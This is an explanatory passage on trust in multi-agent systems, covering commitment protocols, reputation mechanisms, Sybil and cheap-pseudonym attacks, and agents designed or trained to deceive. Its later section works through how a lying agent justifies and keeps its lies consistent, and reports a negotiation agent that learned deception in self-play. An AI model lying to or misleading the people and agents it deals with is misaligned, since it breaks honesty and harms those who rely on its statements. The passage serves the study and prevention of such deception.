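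They worked through an example based on the contract net, the tendering procedure that Smith published in 1980. A cartographer wants a map of oil deposits, and two explorers can supply one. At first the cartographer has only the power to call for proposals, and the explorers have no powers. The call gives the explorers the power to bid and removes the cartographer's power to repeat it. When the bidding deadline passes, the cartographer gains the power to award or reject either bid or to start a new round. It rejects the second explorer's bid and awards the contract to the first, which later reports its result and receives payment.

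The award also obliges the cartographer to reject any remaining bids and the winner to report a result, after which the cartographer must pay. A winner that fails to report in time, or a cartographer that fails to pay, loses the power to take part in another contract net. It can still send bids or calls for proposals, but they are no longer valid.

In this version of the contract net, agents are permitted to do exactly what they are empowered to do. Artikis and colleagues also tested versions in which the rules forbade some valid acts. Their software, the Society Visualiser, computes each agent's current powers, permissions, obligations and penalties from the rules and a list of events. With a second program, designers could find which series of events would lead to a given state, to check for undesirable outcomes before any agent joined.

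### False reports, escaped penalties and the operator's power

Suppose the winning explorer fabricates its map. It has the power to report and does so before the deadline, so its report is valid and fulfils its obligation. The cartographer must then pay for the fabricated map. Designers could add a rule that the map must be accurate, but someone would have to search for the oil to check the map.

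Fornara and Colombetti leave this work to a "notifier", a component that permanently sets each statement to true or false. They do not explain how the notifier gets the information it needs. It could check a payment with a bank, but to check "only one unit is left" it would need access to the warehouse. The textbook's protocol has a similar gap, because it represents delivery by the merchant's own declaration. Read literally, this lets a dishonest merchant discharge its commitment by lying. A real market would need confirmation from a courier or the buyer, either of whom could also lie.

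In Singh's account, which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a sender who informs another agent of something makes three public commitments: that the statement is true, that the sender believes it, and that the sender has reason to know it. The second keeps the old sincerity condition as a public commitment, and Singh accepts that agents in an open environment still cannot safely check it. It can remain part of what a message means, but the institution has to rely on the other two commitments when it decides who is at fault.

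Even the record of messages can be unreliable. The Society Visualiser relies on senders to copy it on each message, which a dishonest member could fail to do. The 2002 model also assumes that no message is lost or delayed. On a real network, a buyer's acceptance may cross with a seller's withdrawal, so that the buyer's agent concludes that the seller is committed and the seller's agent concludes that it is not. Amit Chopra, who worked with Singh on this problem, reformulated the operations on commitments to prevent such disagreements.

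Penalties can also fail to deter theft. Suppose a selling agent can steal 40 euros, or trade honestly and earn 2 euros on each of 100 further sales. Exclusion from the market would cost it 200 euros, so theft is unprofitable. But if its owner can register a new agent for 5 euros and attract just as many customers, exclusion costs only 5 euros and theft becomes profitable. Exclusion also does not deter an owner who was already planning to leave the market.

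Institutions can make escape harder by tying each agent to its owner. *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, by Oey, Warnier and Brazier, describes a platform on which the owner digitally signs a fingerprint of the agent's code, and the platform checks the signature before starting the agent. A separate authority vouches for the owner's identity, for example after seeing a passport. If the agent misbehaves, the platform's operator knows whom to contact, though an owner in another country may ignore a demand for payment or have no money to pay it.

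A seller can also commit in advance to compensate the buyer if it fails to deliver, but it can break this second commitment too. According to the textbook, at some point the only recourse is the surrounding context, such as the local courts.

The institution has a great deal of power because it may assign roles, decide which statements are true, settle disputes and exclude members. Its operator also earns a commission from the sellers it judges. In Singh's framework the group is an agent and can have commitments to its members, so a marketplace could promise to decide every complaint within ten days. But the group is also what Singh calls the court of appeals, so a buyer with a complaint against the marketplace needs a different judge. Singh later studied how participants could govern such systems themselves, an interest strengthened by work on the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a large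 scientific project. Self-government would reduce the operator's power, but the participants would still have to agree on who gets a say.

### How the field judged the two approaches

Chopra and eight colleagues began an assessment of agent communication in 2009 and published it in 2013. They agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts instead of mental states, that FIPA ACL's definitions were unsuitable for such systems, and that commitment was an important concept. Most of them had helped to develop the social approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the field's opinion than a survey would be. But they had different backgrounds, and few had worked together before.

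Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis disagreed with Singh about how much commitments can explain. They doubted that an assertion is a commitment at all. In their view, what an agent asserts "ought" to be true in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. The assertion is normally a reliable sign of how things are, and the agent need not have taken on a personal obligation. Singh replied that they had considered practical commitments but not dialectical ones.

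Frank Dignum objected that commitments do not determine how agents will behave, so they only shift the problem unless an institution regulates that behaviour. Chopra answered that commitments are meant to establish who has failed to comply, and that whether an agent keeps them depends on its internal design. Both points are sound, but they apply at different stages of a purchase. If the seller misses the delivery deadline, the commitment establishes that the seller is at fault, but the buyer's agent also needs a reason to expect delivery when it decides whether to pay. Jamal Bentahar therefore recommended building incentives for trustworthy behaviour into protocols, as Rosenschein and Zlotkin had proposed for negotiation twenty years earlier.

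Around 2001 or 2002, according to Jones and Artikis, FIPA called for alternatives based on publicly accessible factors instead of mental states. Jones and Marco Colombetti both responded, but FIPA did not pursue the idea.

Neither approach had much influence on working software. JADE, a popular Java platform for building agents, provides message types based on FIPA's but does not implement their formal meanings. According to the textbook, no multi-agent system ever used those meanings. Researchers had used commitments to model car insurance claims, foreign exchange transactions and RosettaNet, a set of manufacturing standards. But developers still had no ready-made software for creating and tracking commitments while a system ran, so they generally built systems for independent parties with traditional, lower-level tools.

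## Reputation and the problem of cheap identities, 1996–2010

The second family of replacements for the sincerity condition uses the seller's record to give a buyer's agent, before it pays, a reason to expect delivery. The record is the seller's conduct in earlier dealings, either experienced by the buyer's agent itself or reported by others.

In 1996 Lars Rasmusson and Sverker Janson proposed "soft security", in which participants police one another through reputation, without relying on a central authority. Hard security, such as passwords and digital certificates, establishes who a participant is and what it is authorised to do. Yu and Singh (2000), in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, built on soft security because a seller's agent with a valid certificate can still deliver bad service. They also wrote that most multiagent systems of the time assumed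 benevolence. This supports a similar claim by Davidsson in the same workshop volume, although neither paper counted how many systems did so.

### Learning from repeated dealings

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as an agent's belief that another party will do what it says, or return favours, when that party could gain more by not doing so. An agent can form this belief from its own experience. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the most successful strategy was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

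Ramchurn and colleagues also describe a simulated market by Wu and Sun in which agents adapted their strategies. Sellers learned to exploit agents that always cooperated. Those agents then learned to play tit-for-tat, and the exploitative sellers found that cooperating was more profitable in the long run. Trust emerged without anyone assuming benevolence, but only because the same agents kept meeting. An agent that buys a single item from a stranger has no previous move to copy, so it must ask others about the seller.

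### Yu and Singh's ratings, step by step

In Yu and Singh's mechanism, each agent keeps its own rating of every agent it knows, between −1 and 1. A stranger starts at zero. After each dealing, the agent updates the rating with a reward for good conduct or a larger penalty for bad conduct, so that a reputation is harder to build than to lose.

| Current rating T | After good conduct | After bad conduct |
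|---|---|---|
| Zero | a | −b |
| Positive | T + a(1 − T) | (T − b) / (1 − the smaller of T and b) |
| Negative | (T + a) / (1 − the smaller of −T and a) | T − b(1 + T) |

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.3. Three honest sales raise a new seller's rating to 0.1, 0.19 and then 0.271. If it cheats on the fourth sale, its rating falls to about −0.04, slightly worse than a stranger's. Each agent also sets two thresholds. It cooperates with agents rated above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one, and uses other grounds to decide about those in between.

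The rule is less strict towards a seller that already has a good rating. With the same values, cheating once lowers a rating of 0.6 to 0.43, and four honest sales bring it back to 0.63. A seller could even cheat the same buyer on every fifth sale while its rating rises towards 1 over time. Each honest sale multiplies the gap between the rating and 1 by 0.9, and each dishonest sale divides it by 0.7, so four honest sales and one dishonest sale together shrink the gap by about 6%. A larger penalty or a smaller reward would make this harder. The upper threshold may not help, because the seller's rating can stay above it throughout.

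If the buyer's agent has never dealt with a seller, it asks its neighbours, the agents it usually contacts. They may answer or refer it to others, forming a chain that ends with a witness, an agent that has dealt with the seller. The buyer's agent multiplies the ratings along the chain. Suppose it rates B at 0.8, and B, a witness, rates the seller at −0.5. B's testimony then counts as 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4. The buyer's agent also rates C at 0.5, C rates D at 0.6, and D, another witness, rates the seller at 0.9, so D's testimony counts as 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. The buyer's agent averages the two results to get its initial rating of the seller, −0.065.

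A chain that includes a negative rating always gives a negative result, because two negative ratings would otherwise multiply to a positive one. The buyer's agent also ignores any witness whose own rating along the chain is not positive. If several chains lead to the same witness, the agent counts that witness once, using the chain that gives the witness the highest rating.

Agents that have been cheated also warn their neighbours without being asked, which Yu and Singh call gossip. In their simulations, the average rating of an uncooperative agent fell over about 200 messages as the news spread. A newcomer that cooperated reliably took about 2,000 messages to gain a good average rating.

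Yu and Singh acknowledged that the mechanism does not fully protect against false ratings from malicious agents. It relies on honest raters outnumbering malicious ones, which they compared to the way a democracy relies on its voters to keep out a malicious ruler. The comparison assumes that each participant has only one vote.

### Witnesses that lie

A rating of zero can mean that the buyer's agent knows nothing about a seller, or that good and bad reports cancel out. A later model by Yu and Singh, described in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, uses the mathematical theory of evidence to separate the two cases. An agent divides a total of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "don't know", and assigns all of it to "don't know" for a complete stranger.

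If one witness assigns 0.8 to "trustworthy", another assigns 0.9, and both assign the rest to "don't know", the model combines their testimony into 0.98 for "trustworthy". If the second witness instead assigns 0.9 to "untrustworthy", the model discards the contradictory part, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and scales the remaining 0.28 up to 1. This gives 0.29 for "trustworthy", 0.64 for "untrustworthy" and 0.07 for "don't know". This favors the more confident witness, which is reasonable if both are honest. But a liar can easily claim high confidence, and the calculation does not account for how reliable each witness has been.

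The buyer's agent stops relying on witnesses once it has enough experience of its own, but a short history can mislead it too. The model gives a seller the highest possible score after one good transaction and the lowest after one bad one. A dishonest seller could therefore deliver a cheap item on time, then take the money for an expensive one without delivering it.

Later models also kept records of the witnesses. In TRAVOS, which Luke Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, a buyer's agent compares a witness's earlier reports about sellers with how those sellers then treated the buyer. If sellers that the witness praised often failed to deliver, the agent gives the witness's next recommendation less weight by moving it closer to no opinion. This can work even when most witnesses lie, because the agent checks their reports against its own experience rather than against each other. But the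 agent needs some history with each witness, so it can't use this method to judge a witness with a new name.

### What a good record is worth on eBay

The auction site eBay let researchers test reputation in a real market of strangers. Buyers usually paid before the seller sent the goods. Afterwards, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. eBay displayed a seller's score, which was the number of people who left positive ratings minus the number who left negative ones.

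Sellers with high scores often got better prices, but they might also have had better goods or written better descriptions. To isolate the effect of reputation, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards who had a score above 2,000. The dealer prepared 200 matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. The two lots went on sale in different weeks at the same starting price, and he provided the same service under every name.

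After two pairs were excluded because of a pricing mistake, 198 remained. In these, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical sale of $15. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost 19%. Previous customers also accounted for more of the bidding on the established seller's lots (24%, against 11% for the new names), so some of the premium may reflect personal experience rather than the public score.

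In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought items from three of the new sellers and left one or two negative comments on each. Over another 35 matched pairs, sellers without negative comments sold 16 lots and those with them sold 14, no measurable difference. The sample was small, and the comments came from accounts with no history, so buyers may have distrusted the comments instead of the seller. But Resnick and colleagues thought most buyers had looked at the overall score without clicking through to the details.

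Those buyers missed useful information. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings in early 1999, those with a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating. A software agent could read every comment with little effort, so it might use such a record better than people did.

The comments were less reliable than they looked. Sellers received negative ratings in only about 1% of sales. Yu and Singh report a high correlation between the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other, which suggests both sides returned praise and retaliated against criticism. A buyer who fears retaliation may keep quiet about a late delivery, so the next buyer sees a better record than the seller deserves.

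### Free riding on Gnutella

On Gnutella, a file-sharing network launched in 2000, nobody kept a record of who contributed, and users could download files without offering any. Their programs connected directly to one another to pass on search requests and exchange files, and the network made it very hard to trace a request to its sender.

Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, modified one of these programs to log the messages passing through it for 24 hours. About two thirds of the 33,335 computers they counted shared no files, or almost 70% including computers whose network settings could block transfers. The 1% of computers with the most files offered 37% of the total. Among the computers that shared files, the 1% that responded to the most searches provided nearly half of all responses, but the number of files a computer offered was almost unrelated to how often it responded.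 Many computers that shared files had nothing that others wanted, since 63% of those sharing never responded to a search during the measurement.

Few of these users were malicious. Most were self-interested or had not thought about it, and their programs behaved accordingly. On Napster, another file-sharing service, Adar and Huberman even saw some people with fast connections claim to be using slow modems so that others would not download from them.

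Counting contributions would not necessarily have solved the problem. Some older bulletin boards required users to upload files before downloading any, and users responded by uploading their own bad artwork or randomly generated text. A record of how much each agent contributes therefore has to include some judgement of quality, which again depends on honest raters.

People kept using Gnutella despite free riding, but the work was concentrated on a few computers as a result. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine, 2005) reported that the network's overall performance was getting worse, although another measurement from the same period showed much less free riding than in 2000.

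### When cheating and rejoining pays

Reputation deters a seller only if a bad record follows it. On eBay, a seller could register again and start with a score of zero. Suppose an established seller receives 40 euros for an item that costs it 30 to buy and send. A newcomer receives 37, roughly the difference in the eBay experiment. Let G be what the seller gains by cheating, F the cost of a new name, d the income it loses on each sale as a newcomer, and n the number of sales it needs to regain its standing. Cheating and rejoining pays if

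G > F + n × d.

The seller saves 30 euros by taking one buyer's money and sending nothing. If a new name is free, the seller then loses 3 euros per sale until it rebuilds its record, so cheating is profitable if that takes fewer than ten sales. It would probably take longer, since the new sellers in the eBay experiment collected up to 17 positive ratings without any measurable improvement in what buyers would pay.

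But a seller can cheat more than one buyer. If it takes payments from 20 buyers before the first one complains, it saves 600 euros, and the theft is profitable unless rebuilding its reputation takes at least 200 sales. The deterrent thus depends on both the value of a good reputation and how quickly complaints spread.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied how a whole community might respond to this problem. In its model, randomly matched players play a prisoner's dilemma each round. Each receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new player.

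If players cannot change names, they can cooperate with everyone except those that cheated in the previous round, so cheating brings no net gain. A player that can change names freely can cheat every round, collect a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single defection, but then one malicious player, or one that pressed the wrong key by accident, would end cooperation for everyone.

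A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues": newcomers cooperate, while established players sometimes defect against them. Suppose the population is large, mistakes are negligible and a tenth of the players leave after each round. An established player that cheats gains 1 extra point immediately, but there is a 0.9 probability that it stays in the game and must start again as a newcomer.

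Let q be how often established players defect against newcomers. The cheater now has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established player, and loses 2 points whenever that player defects. It also gives up the 0.1 chance of meeting a newcomer and gaining 1 point by defecting. Its expected loss is therefore

0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q.

Players gain nothing by cheating once this loss reaches 1, so established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to deter it. Honest newcomers are exploited too, because they can't be told apart from cheaters who have taken new names. This exploitation lowers the average payoff per round from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can do substantially better as long as new names are free.

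Real communities have similar customs. Friedman and Resnick report that when strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. The burden on newcomers can also be less visible. After a support group for parents of premature babies discovered that a member had invented her story, the group began to check whether people really were such parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

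An entry fee is a more direct form of dues, but it affects rich and poor owners differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. With the same departure rate as before, a fee has to be about 111 units to outweigh what a rich player gains by cheating once. A poor player would stay away, because to it the fee is a loss of 111 points and it can expect to gain only 10 over its whole time in the community. A fee low enough for the poor player to join would not stop the rich one from cheating repeatedly.

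### One party with many names

The cheaters in this model use their names one after another. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, considered an attacker that uses many names at once. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to distort votes, ratings or other shared decisions. An agent on a network sees only messages and the names attached to them, so it cannot directly tell whether two names belong to two parties.

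Suppose 40 honest buyers rate a dishonest seller at −0.5 on average, and the seller creates false raters that each give it +1. Twenty false ratings cancel the honest total of −20, so the 21st makes the seller's simple average positive.

Yu and Singh's mechanism makes it harder for a seller to outweigh honest witnesses with false ones, because it weights each testimony by trust in the witness. If the buyer's agent rates each honest witness at 0.8, their testimonies add up to −16. A false witness that has behaved well once and earned a rating of 0.1 contributes at most 0.1, so the seller needs more than 160 false witnesses to make the total positive.

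Weighting fails if false witnesses can vouch for one another. Suppose the buyer's agent rates one accomplice at 0.5. The accomplice can refer it to any number of false witnesses and rate each of them at almost 1, so that each counts for almost 0.5. The seller then needs only 33 false witnesses. The rule against counting a witness twice does not help, because every false name counts as a different witness. If names are free, creating 161 of them may not be much harder than creating 21.

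An agent could try to limit false names by demanding work that one computer cannot do many times over. For example, it could send each name a different puzzle that takes a minute to solve and accept only those that answer within the minute. Douceur proved several limits on such tests:

- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can still pass as 50 participants.
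- If the agent does not test all names at the same time, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create as many names as it likes.
- If an agent accepts any name that ten accepted names vouch for, ten dishonest participants can introduce an unlimited number of false ones.
- If 1,000 honest participants carry out their tests at different times and ten vouchers are enough, even an attacker with the weakest computer can obtain 100 names, by presenting a different one to each group of ten.

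The puzzles would therefore have to reach everyone at once, and everyone would need computers of nearly equal power. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network and concluded that such a network needs a trusted authority to verify that different names belong to different parties.

Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. One storage system that Douceur describes identified each computer partly by its Internet address, and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. A change in how computers obtain their addresses could make false identities easier to create, even if the storage system did not change.

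The result applies to participants that start as strangers and have no trusted authority. A buyer's agent can still rely on witnesses its owner knows personally, but they can supply far fewer reports than an open network could.

### What identification adds

An authority can prevent these attacks without revealing everyone's name. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at MIT, argued in 2008 that accountability is usually undermined because people can discard an online identity and get another, not because they are anonymous. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would meet in person and each receive one online persona.

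Friedman and Resnick designed what they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, which lets an authority certify one pseudonym per person without seeing the pseudonym. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper. A participant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The authority checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the authority's signature onto the sheet. The participant can then take out the sheet and show that the authority certified the pseudonym. Encryption can do the same with electronic messages.

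People may still use uncertified names, but members can treat those names with suspicion. A newcomer with a certified pseudonym no longer has to accept worse treatment at first, because it cannot cheat and return with another. Each person also gets only one certified vote on a seller.

The scheme moves the difficulty to the authority, which has to recognise each applicant. This is hard with people and harder with firms, since one owner may legally control many companies. If the authority issues one name per company, that owner can buy several votes by registering several companies. Participants also have to trust the authority not to issue extra names to its friends.

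A buyer who has lost money can warn others about a seller's pseudonym, but needs its owner's real identity to go to court, which is why some institutions require owners to register. Registration makes the threat of punishment more credible, so the seller may behave better. But verification only establishes who the seller is, and a registered firm's signature on "in stock, 40 euros" would be valid even if its warehouse were empty.

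## Agents built or trained to deceive, 2003–2026

Commitments, reputation and registration protect agents against liars but do not explain how liars work. From about 2003, some researchers built agents that could lie and studied them directly. *Towards deception in agents* (2003) describes a test-bed, a small artificial society whose agents work together and exchange information that may be deceptive. The agents range from benevolent to selfish and also differ in trustworthiness, so an experimenter can vary helpfulness and honesty separately. Some agents have mood swings when deceived, while others hardly react. The experiments showed how levels of trustworthiness affected the whole group's performance.

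De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) challenged the sincerity assumption in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* by modelling the agent that lies. Castelfranchi, who had forecast artificial liars in 2000, was a co-author. The lying agent plans a message by estimating its effect on the receiver's mind, including how plausible the content will seem and how well informed the source will appear. A seller's agent that planned this way might claim that only one unit of a popular item is left, but not make the same claim about an item nobody wants, because it would seem implausible.

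Work on deceptive agents remained rare. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) found 10,493 AI publications from 2000 to early 2022 with "trust" in the title or abstract, compared with 1,480 with "deception".

### Lying without a message type for lies

KQML and FIPA ACL have no message type for lying, and adding one would not help, because each message shows its type. An agent that sent a "lie" message with the content "in stock" would reveal that it was lying. Sklar, Parsons and Davies made this point in 2004 in *When is it okay to lie?*, where they tried to add lying to their own system for dialogue between agents.

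Their system had required agents to tell the truth. An agent could assert a statement only if it had an acceptable argument for it, drawn from its own beliefs or from what the other agent had said. The other agent could challenge the assertion, and the speaker then had to give its reasons. This followed Singh's idea that the meaning of a message should be open to public dispute. But the truth requirement also ruled out lies that seemed useful, such as a teacher giving a wrong answer to prompt a pupil to explain the right one.

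The solution keeps the ordinary "assert" message and changes what the sender may draw on. Let Σ be the sender's beliefs, CS the other agent's public statements, and J a set of false statements that the sender does not believe but holds ready to justify its lies. The sender can assert q as a lie if

- Σ and CS together support "not q", and
- Σ, CS and J together support q.

Suppose the seller's record shows no units, but its agent asserts "in stock". When the buyer's agent challenges this, the seller's agent replies with a statement from J that a delivery arrived this morning. If the buyer's agent asks who delivered it, the seller's agent must add another false statement to J. The seller's agent could instead put only the claim itself in J, which Sklar and her colleagues call a barefaced lie.

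A liar that deals with several agents also has to remember what it has told each of them, so it keeps a separate J for each one. For example, a seller with 200 units might tell one buyer's agent that only one is left, to hurry it, and tell another that 500 are ready, to win a bulk order. If the two agents share what they were told, they will discover the contradiction. A more careful liar tells every agent the same lie and enters it in every J. When the liar retracts a lie, it removes that lie from the set.

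Sklar and colleagues argue that computing a justification for a lie is generally no harder than computing one for a truth, and may be easier in the short term. Lying becomes harder later, because each challenge can require more falsehoods, and each falsehood limits what the liar can say without contradicting itself. A buyer's agent can therefore look for lies by asking for reasons and comparing the answers with what other buyers heard. Neither method exposes a liar whose false story is consistent and hard to check.

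Their formal rule counts any assertion that contradicts the speaker's beliefs as a lie, whatever the speaker's purpose. It therefore covers both the teacher, who wants the pupil to reject her answer, and a car buyer's agent that understates its budget to mislead the seller.

### Lies, bullshit and misleading truths

Logicians tried to write the missing intention into their definitions. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared several attempts with the conditions that most philosophers accept. A definition of lying from 2010 by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues met all of them. Here B_i φ again means that agent i believes φ, C_ij φ means that i communicates φ to j, and I_i φ means that i intends to make φ true. Agent i lies to j if

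C_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ.

In words, i tells j something that i believes to be false, intending j to believe it.

Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, replaces the middle condition with the speaker believing neither that the statement is true nor that it is false. In Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, a liar has access to the truth, but a bullshitter does not need it. A seller's agent that answers "in stock" to every question without consulting its record is bullshitting. Sakama and colleagues recommend intentional bullshit over lying where possible, because it departs less from what the speaker believes. That may help the speaker stay consistent, but a buyer who pays for a missing item loses 40 euros either way.

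A misleading truth, or half-truth, is a true statement that the speaker uses to create a false belief. In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent truthfully remarks that the parquet shines brightly so that a customer will conclude it is high quality. If the customer is a carpenter who knows better, the attempt fails and no deception has occurred, whereas a lie that fails is still a lie.

The sincerity condition in FIPA's "inform" treats these cases differently.

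| What the seller's agent believes | What it states | Kind of statement | Sincerity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is in stock | "In stock" | Lie | Broken |
| Nothing either way, because it never checks | "In stock" | Bullshit | Broken |
| The total will be 65 euros, including a compulsory fee | "The price is 40 euros" | Misleading truth | Met |
| A unit is in stock, because its record is out of date | "In stock" | Honest error | Met |

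### A definition based on behaviour

These formulas take an agent's beliefs and intentions as given, so they are open to Singh's objection that nobody can look up beliefs and intentions in most programs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition that infers them from what an agent does and what it would do under other conditions. The definition applies to structural causal games, which are models that specify which events affect others and what each agent can observe. Each agent has a policy, a rule that chooses its action based on what it observes. A researcher can change one part of the model and calculate what would have happened.

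- **Belief.** An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
- **Intention.** An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over an alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, it would be willing to choose the alternative.
- **Deception.** Agent S deceives agent T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

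Suppose the seller has the item nine times in ten. The buyer pays in advance, as in the earlier purchase, and gains 10 euros if the item arrives or loses 40 if it does not. The seller gains 10 euros from an honest sale and 40 from taking the money and sending nothing, but each false message costs it 1 euro in complaint handling. The seller's agent always says "in stock". The buyer's agent pays whenever it receives this message, because paying earns it 5 euros on average. Neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone.

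Now consider the one case in ten in which the shelf is empty, and let φ be "the item is in stock".

The buyer's agent pays, as it would if it had seen the item, but it would have refused if it had seen the empty shelf. It therefore falsely believes φ. The seller's agent sends the same message whatever is on the shelf, so it does not count as believing φ. If the buyer's agent were certain to pay, the seller's agent would prefer the honest policy, which saves it 1 euro. It therefore chose the dishonest policy with the intention of making the buyer's agent pay, and all three conditions for deception hold.

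An honest seller's agent with an outdated record does not meet the last condition. It says "in stock" but would have said "sold out" if it had seen the empty shelf, so it believes φ and is mistaken. The definition also covers bullshit, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe φ. It covers misleading truths as well, because it does not mention statements.

But it misses lies that don't affect a decision. If the buyer's agent would pay 40 euros however many units were left, the false claim "only one left" cannot give the agent a belief in this sense. Like Wooldridge's test of knowledge, it also requires access that a stranger is unlikely to grant, in this case to the agents' policies or to a way to rerun the agents under other conditions.

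Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to prevent agents from learning to deceive. One method trained an agent as if its actions could not affect the other agent's decision. Another, called shielding, checked each new policy in every possible situation and rejected it if it was deceptive in any of them. Both methods produced the best honest policy in a game where a weak army could pretend to be strong.

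In their other game, one agent reports a number that the other has to guess. The reporting agent earns points when the guess is right, but one time in ten it could earn more by misleading the guesser. It learned nothing under the method that removed all influence, because it could earn points only by influencing the guesser. Shielding still produced the best honest policy. A seller's agent also has to influence buyers to do its job, so shielding would suit it better in principle. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and it has to check every situation, which is practical only in very small games.

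### How dishonesty spreads in simulated societies

Whether an agent gains by lying also depends on how many others lie and how many check for lies. Researchers study this with evolutionary simulations, in which agents copy strategies that score well. Kopp, Korb and Mills found in *Information-theoretic models of deception* (2018) that even a very small group of deceivers that briefly enters a much larger population can shift it towards agents that always defect. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues studied in *The evolution of deception* (2021) how deception emerges under competition in public goods games, in which members contribute to something that benefits everyone.

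*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) models the spread of lies, bullshit and deception. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) describes one of the games from that paper. Deceivers try to create false beliefs, truth-tellers are honest and do not check what others tell them, and investigators are honest and do check. Exploiting a truth-teller adds 0.5 to a deceiver's score, checking subtracts 0.25 from an investigator's, and deceiving subtracts θ from a deceiver's. The scores measure each agent's advantage over the other, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

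A deceiver scores 0.5 − θ against a truth-teller and 0.25 − θ against an investigator. A truth-teller always scores 0.25 against an investigator, because only the investigator loses points for checking.

| Cost of deceiving, θ | Deceiver against truth-teller | Deceiver against investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.15 | Deceivers beat both others |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.15 | Each strategy beats one and loses to the other |
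| 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.35 | Truth-tellers beat both others |

At the middle penalty for checking, the mix of strategies cycles. Deceivers multiply by exploiting truth-tellers, then investigators multiply by catching deceivers, and truth-tellers overtake investigators because they avoid the penalty. If any agent can meet any other, all three strategies do equally well only when 50% of agents deceive, 30% tell the truth and 20% investigate.

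Song and colleagues (2024) found that deception becomes stable in their model only when agents want to outdo others, not when they care solely about their own payoffs. This limits how well the model applies to ordinary trade. A sale that leaves the buyer and the seller each 10 euros better off gives neither an advantage over the other, so it would count as zero. The model fits two suppliers competing for one contract better than a buyer and a seller who both want a deal.

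Song and colleagues then asked whether adding reliably honest agents would help. They simulated 900 agents with θ at 0.4 and fixed some of them permanently as truth-tellers or as investigators, while the rest could still change strategy. The table shows the largest effect they reported for each kind of network and the share of fixed agents that produced it.

| Who meets whom | With fixed truth-tellers: deceivers among the rest | With fixed investigators: truth-tellers among the rest |
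|---|---|---|
| Each agent meets four neighbours | 85.1% (13% fixed) | 66.0% (29% fixed) |
| A few agents have many contacts | 88.8% (2% fixed) | 74.1% (1% fixed) |
| Everyone meets everyone | 70.0% (30% fixed) | 80.0% (20% fixed) |

Permanent truth-tellers made deception more common because deceivers could keep exploiting them. Investigators, which resemble the police agents Davidsson proposed, encouraged honesty, but increasing their share beyond the levels in the table weakened the effect.

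The simulation also penalized exposed deceivers, and the penalty moved the population away from truth-telling. This is weak evidence against real penalties, because at this cost of deceiving, setting the penalty parameter to 0.4 reduces a deceiver's loss against an investigator from 0.15 to 0.09 instead of increasing it.

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) describes another simulation, in which agents differed in how many levels deep they could reason about each other's minds. Investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them, which gives deceivers an incentive to reason more deeply too.

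### From programmed lies to learned ones

Sklar and colleagues' agents could lie because their designers had given them a place to store lies, but a trained agent may not need one. Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to better results, so if false statements lead to better deals, the agent can learn to make them. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) cites an early example by Lewis and colleagues, whose negotiation agent learned to deceive by practising against itself (self-play), although nobody had designed it to do so.

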